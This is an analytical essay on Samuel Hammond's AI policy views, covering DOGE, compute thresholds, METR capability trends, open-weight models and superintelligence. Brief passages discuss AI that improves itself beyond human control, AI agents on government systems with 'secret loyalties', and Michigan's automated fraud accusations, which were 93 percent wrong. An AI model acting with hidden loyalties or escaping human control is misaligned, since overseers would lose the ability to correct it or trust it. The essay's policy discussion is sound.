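By September 2025, DOGE had saved little money and produced few successful automations, according to Schneier on Security's *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government* (2025). Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that DOGE may have made AI harder for agencies to adopt by presenting it as a way to cut jobs. Hammond himself called DOGE's record mixed when he spoke to the Center for Humane Technology in June 2025.

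His own theory seems to warrant a harsher verdict on DOGE. He had argued that services must improve before government can shrink, and that sabotaging them leads to more government. DOGE cut first and lost many of the people who could have improved those services.

In *AI as Social Technology*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi object to the whole approach. They think enthusiasts for AI in government picture a bureaucracy as a machine for passing orders down, with officials as the source of error. But officials at every level also have to choose between goals that can't be measured on a common scale. The New Deal's Work Projects Administration, for instance, had to weigh stimulating the economy against helping the unemployed immediately. Software can't find the optimal answer until somebody has decided how much each goal matters, which is a political choice. This is a good argument against replacing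 officials wholesale, but a much weaker one against using AI to check an address or summarize a file.

### Pahlka's diagnosis

Pahlka had given Kosloff a different account of the problem in The Realignment's *How Government Limped into the Digital Age* (June 13, 2023). They discussed how government's industrial-era culture holds it back, and the summary lists "why the answer isn't more money or more technology" among their topics. In a radio interview that week, rebroadcast as WBUR's *'Recoding America' author Jennifer Pahlka on how we can reshape our government* (2024), she said policymakers treat implementation as a detail for less important people.

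Pahlka developed the argument with Andrew Greenway, a British specialist in digital government. They say public servants are diligent but work within structures and processes that no longer fit the job (Pahlka and Greenway, 2025). One of their examples is a power project that the government "fast-tracked" and then took 17 years to approve. Pahlka's favorite case is New Jersey's unemployment insurance, which has 7,119 pages of regulations.

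Hammond agrees with much of this. He blames "process accumulation" and "kludgeocracy," Steven Teles's word for government by piled-up patches, and expects both to stop agencies from adapting to AI. He and Jen Pahlka differ more on what will force a change. Hammond thinks technology will make the old institutions untenable whether or not anyone reforms them. Pahlka told ChinaTalk that AI could help governments cut through their rules but can't supply the political will, since nearly every dysfunctional policy benefits somebody.

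If she is right, an AI system could read all 7,119 pages in minutes and list the contradictions, but New Jersey would still have to persuade people to give up the rules that suit them. AI could even make this harder, because once it can apply all those pages, officials have less reason to shorten them and can easily add more.

DOGE's experience supports Pahlka's view on culture. *Estonian E-Government*, whose author has worked in Estonia's government and advised members of Congress, says many supposed legal constraints turned out to be cultural norms once DOGE ignored them. Pahlka agrees that government needs disruption, but *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government*, from Conversations with Tyler, presents her as looking for a way to get it without DOGE's chaos. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, on his newsletter Programmable Mutter, Farrell writes that DOGE's supporters wanted officials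 to answer to the people at the top, while reformers like Pahlka want to trust officials more and free them to respond to the public. Hammond's plan doesn't fit neatly into either camp, because he also wants private platforms to take over some of the government's work.

### Procedure as a protection

Some of the rules that slow government down protect people from it. The UnPopulist's *No, We Do Not Need a 'Good' DOGE* argues that DOGE was unconstitutional rather than admirably bold. Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency let software accuse claimants of fraud without human review. The agency later checked about 22,000 of these accusations and found that 93 percent were wrong. Holding a hearing before each penalty would have slowed the process but spared many of the people wrongly accused.

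Pahlka replies that delay hurts people too. Geyiktepe reports her saying at Harvard that rules meant to ensure fairness can together paralyze a service, especially in a crisis. Someone who waits five months for unemployment benefits may lose their apartment even though all their procedural rights were respected. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, goes further and doubts that these procedures ensure democratic control. As agencies became too complex for courts and Congress to follow, the law replaced checks on substance with checks on procedure, which he thinks have piled up and made agencies rigid.

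But in earlier work, Caputo (2025) warns that officials who delegate decisions to AI may not understand them, and that the public may stop seeing them as legitimate. Reformers therefore need to be careful about which steps they remove. Asking a claimant for a wage record that another agency already holds protects nobody, and Estonia's system makes the request unnecessary. A hearing for someone accused of fraud becomes more important when the accusation comes from software, and it will still need an official with time to listen.

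## Which AI risks Hammond would regulate

Hammond wants fewer rules for the people who use AI and closer supervision of the few companies that build the most capable models. He set out both positions in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ninety-five theses on AI*, which first appeared in his newsletter in May 2024. The list has ten sections, each with a claim as its heading. The first six contain 61 theses and cover the laboratories, regulation, the pace of progress, open-weight models, the dispute over whether to speed AI up or slow it down, and superintelligence. The next two deal with technology as a cause of regime change, and the last two with risks people dismiss as science fiction and with biology. Most theses are one sentence long and give no argument, so readers often have to infer the reasoning from neighboring theses.

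### A few laboratories and everyone else

Hammond wants the government to monitor frontier models, the most capable at any given time, and to make their developers run safety tests and disclose the results. He thinks even people who doubt that AGI is near should favor this, because a government already monitoring the models can act quickly if the doubters turn out to be wrong. He considers most other proposals for AI regulation ill-conceived or premature. A comprehensive law, he argues, would lock in definitions while the technology is still changing, and most of the legal barriers to using AI are in older laws. He would combine targeted rules for the laboratories with deregulation in most other sectors.

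These views are compatible because the two kinds of regulation differ in who has to comply. If legislators regulate AI by its uses, as the European Union's AI Act largely does, a hospital, a school and a bank may each have to classify and document their systems. A rule for frontier laboratories applies to perhaps half a dozen companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer who thinks AI could kill everyone, agrees with Hammond. In *I got 95 theses but a glitch ain't one*, he says that policing every use would naturally end in universal surveillance. Of all the theses on Hammond's list, he agreed with 71 and disagreed with 23.

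Supervising laboratories would address only some of the dangers Hammond describes. It might catch a model that helps people build weapons, but it would do nothing about the lawsuits and benefit claims that people write with harmless models. Hammond also predicts in his theses that the rapid spread of human-level agents would probably destabilize most American institutions. He still favors faster adoption, because he thinks institutions adapt, and people build defenses, by using the technology. That is plausible for companies, but DOGE's record gives less reason to expect it of government.

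### What became of the compute threshold

Regulators can use a compute threshold to decide which models to watch. The threshold applies to a model once its training has used more than a set amount of computation. Engineers estimate that amount by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) and the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

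That would have put it just over the 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers above it to report their training plans, security measures and test results. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defense. Hammond thought this appropriate and called compute thresholds as light-touch and well-targeted as regulation gets, though only as a temporary measure.

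A fixed computation threshold goes out of date. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take an eighth as many in two years, well under the threshold. A threshold can also miss capable models because developers can train a small model on a large one's outputs and get much of the ability for far less computation. Mowshowitz therefore seems too generous when he says a threshold's mistakes are false positives, where a company uses a lot of computation and gets a poor model. In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill aimed at models that cost more than $100 million to train, saying smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

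President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, so the federal threshold lasted less than 15 months. A year after his veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which again uses 10²⁶ operations and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also apply to frontier developers. The test Hammond liked therefore survived in state law, although he had urged states to avoid an incompatible patchwork of safety rules. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California has since proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for laboratories.

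The Trump administration resumed AI oversight in 2026 without publicly stating a threshold. In *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, Cameron (2026) reports that in June it asked companies for up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The arrangement was voluntary and gave officials no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). By October it looked more like what Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called a "de facto" licensing system. Conner noted that the administration had not published the framework, so outsiders couldn't tell which models it covered.

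Six companies also signed an accord with Trump in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Much of the oversight Hammond asked for in 2024 is now in place, but without the simple public test for deciding who is covered.

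### The charge of protecting incumbents

The investor Marc Andreessen made the best-known argument against this kind of oversight in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He compared the campaign for AI safety to Prohibition, when Baptists' sincere support for the ban helped the bootleggers who profited from it. In his comparison, the bootleggers are AI executives who want the government to protect them from startups and open-source competitors.

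Hammond replies that testing and disclosure are no real barrier for a company that can spend $100 million on a training run. If the tests cost $2 million, they add 2 percent to that expense. Mowshowitz concedes that the cost of testing could in theory grow to tens of millions, but he thinks a developer should worry more about failing the tests than about paying for them.

Andreessen's objection is stronger against the 2026 arrangements. An unpublished framework keeps a startup from working out whether a rule will apply to it before it raises money, as it could with a published threshold. The six companies that deal regularly with the White House can probably find out more easily.

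Hammond's theses also put a high value on official discretion when events are moving fast. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows the risk of such discretion. Hegseth had declared the company a supply chain risk because it refused his demands about its Claude models, and a federal court in California ruled in August 2026 that this was retaliation in violation of the First Amendment, according to the technology-policy site Techdirt. A month later, a federal appeals court upheld the company's exclusion from military contracts, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

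The limits of this power are therefore unsettled. A laboratory that has to show officials its most sensitive test results has good reason to care whether those officials can punish it over an unrelated matter. Published criteria and an independent regulator would help, though they would slow the process somewhat.

### The pace of progress

Hammond wrote in 2024 that AI progress would be faster for the foreseeable future than it had been in the previous 12 months. The claim was bolder then than it seems now, because the models released in the year after GPT-4 were only slightly better than GPT-4. Mowshowitz gave the claim about an 85 percent chance of being right over the next five years.

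The evaluator METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks the model completes half the time. The best models managed about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 they had reached up to 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's original estimate was a doubling every seven months, which would have turned one hour into about seven over the same period. The comparison is rough because METR has moved to harder tasks, which are still largely software tasks. But no plausible correction would turn this growth into a plateau, so Hammond was right.

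Hammond also correctly predicted that exceeding human-level reasoning would take methods beyond predicting the next word, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for success. He expected these methods to benefit from scale as soon as they worked. Four months later, OpenAI released o1, a model trained this way to reason at length, and other laboratories followed.

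His doubts about a "foom," a sudden jump to godlike ability, are harder to judge. He thought limited computing power would prevent one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, that AI's own research work probably accounts for most of the acceleration, and that there is no sign yet of a bottleneck.

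Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes the process as a loop in which better models supply more research labor, which increases total research effort, which produces better models. He thinks the doubling shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments doesn't cancel out the extra labor from the start, but a shortage could still slow progress later. Hammond's thesis still holds, though by a smaller margin. He had also hedged it by adding that slow take-offs eventually become fast ones.

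The assessment is also useful evidence about voluntary oversight. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw that evidence and could say some was missing, but the public and other researchers can't check it. Under mandatory disclosure, officials could at least see the evidence themselves.

Fast progress also supports Hammond's warning about comprehensive laws. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills before Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon would double five times in that period, from 27 hours to 864, or about five months of full-time work. The bill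 would also give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, which is closer to the flexible authority Hammond prefers.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them after release. Hammond calls the dispute over such models mostly a red herring. He said in 2024 that no major open model had yet been dangerous, and that the most dangerous ones would be expensive, so large companies would build them first. He thought that trying to restrict abilities already widely available would be pointless and would keep defensive tools from people who need them. But he likened releasing some models to releasing an exotic animal into the wild, which is a felony. He would leave ordinary open models alone and watch the most advanced models for one that nobody should release.

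His forecasts here were weaker. He expected the gap between open and proprietary models to grow, but Epoch AI's estimates of the lag fell from about a year in late 2024 to about three months a year later. Progress has also sped up, so a model six months behind at METR's latest doubling rate is about as far behind, in time horizon, as a model a year behind was at the old rate. Even with that adjustment, the three-month lag is a smaller gap than the earlier one-year lag.

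He also said the debate was mainly about Meta, then the leading American developer of open models. That was no longer true by January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and Chinese companies have since produced many of the strongest open models. This weakens the case for relying on oversight of American laboratories, since the US government can't make Chinese developers disclose their tests.

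Hammond predicted that within two years, frontier models would have abilities that even many advocates of open source would consider too dangerous to release openly. Mowshowitz gave this about a 25 percent chance, because he expected advocates to keep supporting open release until a catastrophe happened. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that his company would need to be careful about what it open-sourced, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Zuckerberg is an important convert, but his example doesn't show that many other advocates changed their minds.

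### Superintelligence as a choice

Hammond distinguishes the spread of AI, which he considers inevitable, from superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person or group. He wrote that building a "unified superintelligence" is an "ideological goal." Two or three American companies were driving the race to build one in 2024, and they had considerable freedom to do something else. People could use advanced AI to cure diseases or develop fusion power without building a superintelligence. Hammond thinks a superintelligence would be dangerous even if its makers could control it, and he calls it a direct threat to the sovereign, presumably because a company that controlled one would rival the state.

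Mowshowitz agrees about the danger but doubts that anyone can make this choice in practice. He said in 2024 that superintelligence seemed extremely difficult to avoid entirely, and wondered how long the companies' freedom would last as pressure on them grew. In November 2026 he warned that AI might be able to improve itself without human help within a year. He thinks the laboratories could still stop, or others could stop them, but if AI does reach that point so soon, he expects it to go badly and probably kill everyone.

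If he is right, Hammond's proposals are too weak, because a laboratory could test every model, honestly disclose every result, and still build something nobody can control. The SAFE AI Act goes further. It would let regulators limit how fast capabilities grow and require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let regulators ban fully automated AI research.

Constantin (2026) reported on November 30, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want laboratories to agree on how capable superintelligence should become, with safeguards required before each increase in capability. This supports Hammond's view that the builders have a choice. Altman and Brockman's call for an agreement also suggests that they don't expect to hold back alone, which was Mowshowitz's point.

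Hammond has changed how he uses the word "superintelligence." On November 2, 2026, he renamed his AI policy program and wrote in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team* that today's frontier models are already "Super Intelligent by any commonsense definition." He now applies the term to persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several respects, a much lower bar than the old definition of a single system more capable than any group of people. People can still decide not to build superintelligence in the old sense, but the announcement is about preparing policymakers and doesn't make the case for refusing. The program's new name also matches the language of the White House, which had issued a "super intelligence" executive order five weeks earlier, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

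### Trump, deterrence and government agents

In 2024 Hammond said it wasn't obvious whether Trump or Biden would be better at reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe. But he argued that the more someone expects AI to go badly by default, the more they should favor Trump, because his presidency would be much less predictable. Suppose outcomes follow a bell curve with an average of −10, and anything above zero is good. Increasing the standard deviation from 5 to 10 raises the chance of a good outcome from about 2 percent to about 16 percent. If the average were +10, the same change would lower the chance from about 98 percent to about 84 percent.

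The argument fails if the less predictable candidate also worsens the average outcome enough. Mowshowitz thought Biden was better on balance, because Biden had issued the order on AI and Trump had promised to repeal it. Trump repealed it, and in 2026 his administration built a system of pre-release review that goes further than the order in some ways. Hammond was right about the unpredictability, but it is still unclear whether it has made the country safer.

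In March 2025 Hammond discussed deterrence with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks had just published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that if one country seemed close to building a superintelligence that would let it dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by attacking data centers. Since every country knows this, none should risk racing to build one. The argument extends Hammond's claim about the sovereign to foreign governments. Deterrence depends on rivals noticing the project in time and being able to stop it without starting a war, and both become harder as AI research speeds up.

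Hammond still holds his main position, that frontier AI needs a separate policy from ordinary software. He seems to have changed his view on the government's own use of AI. In 2024 he warned that extra process and oversight for agencies adopting AI would make systemic government failure more likely. In the November 2026 announcement, he highlights his team's work on the danger of letting untested AI agents onto government systems, because they might have "secret loyalties" to someone else. Testing them first would add more process, and short-staffed agencies would have to wait for the results.
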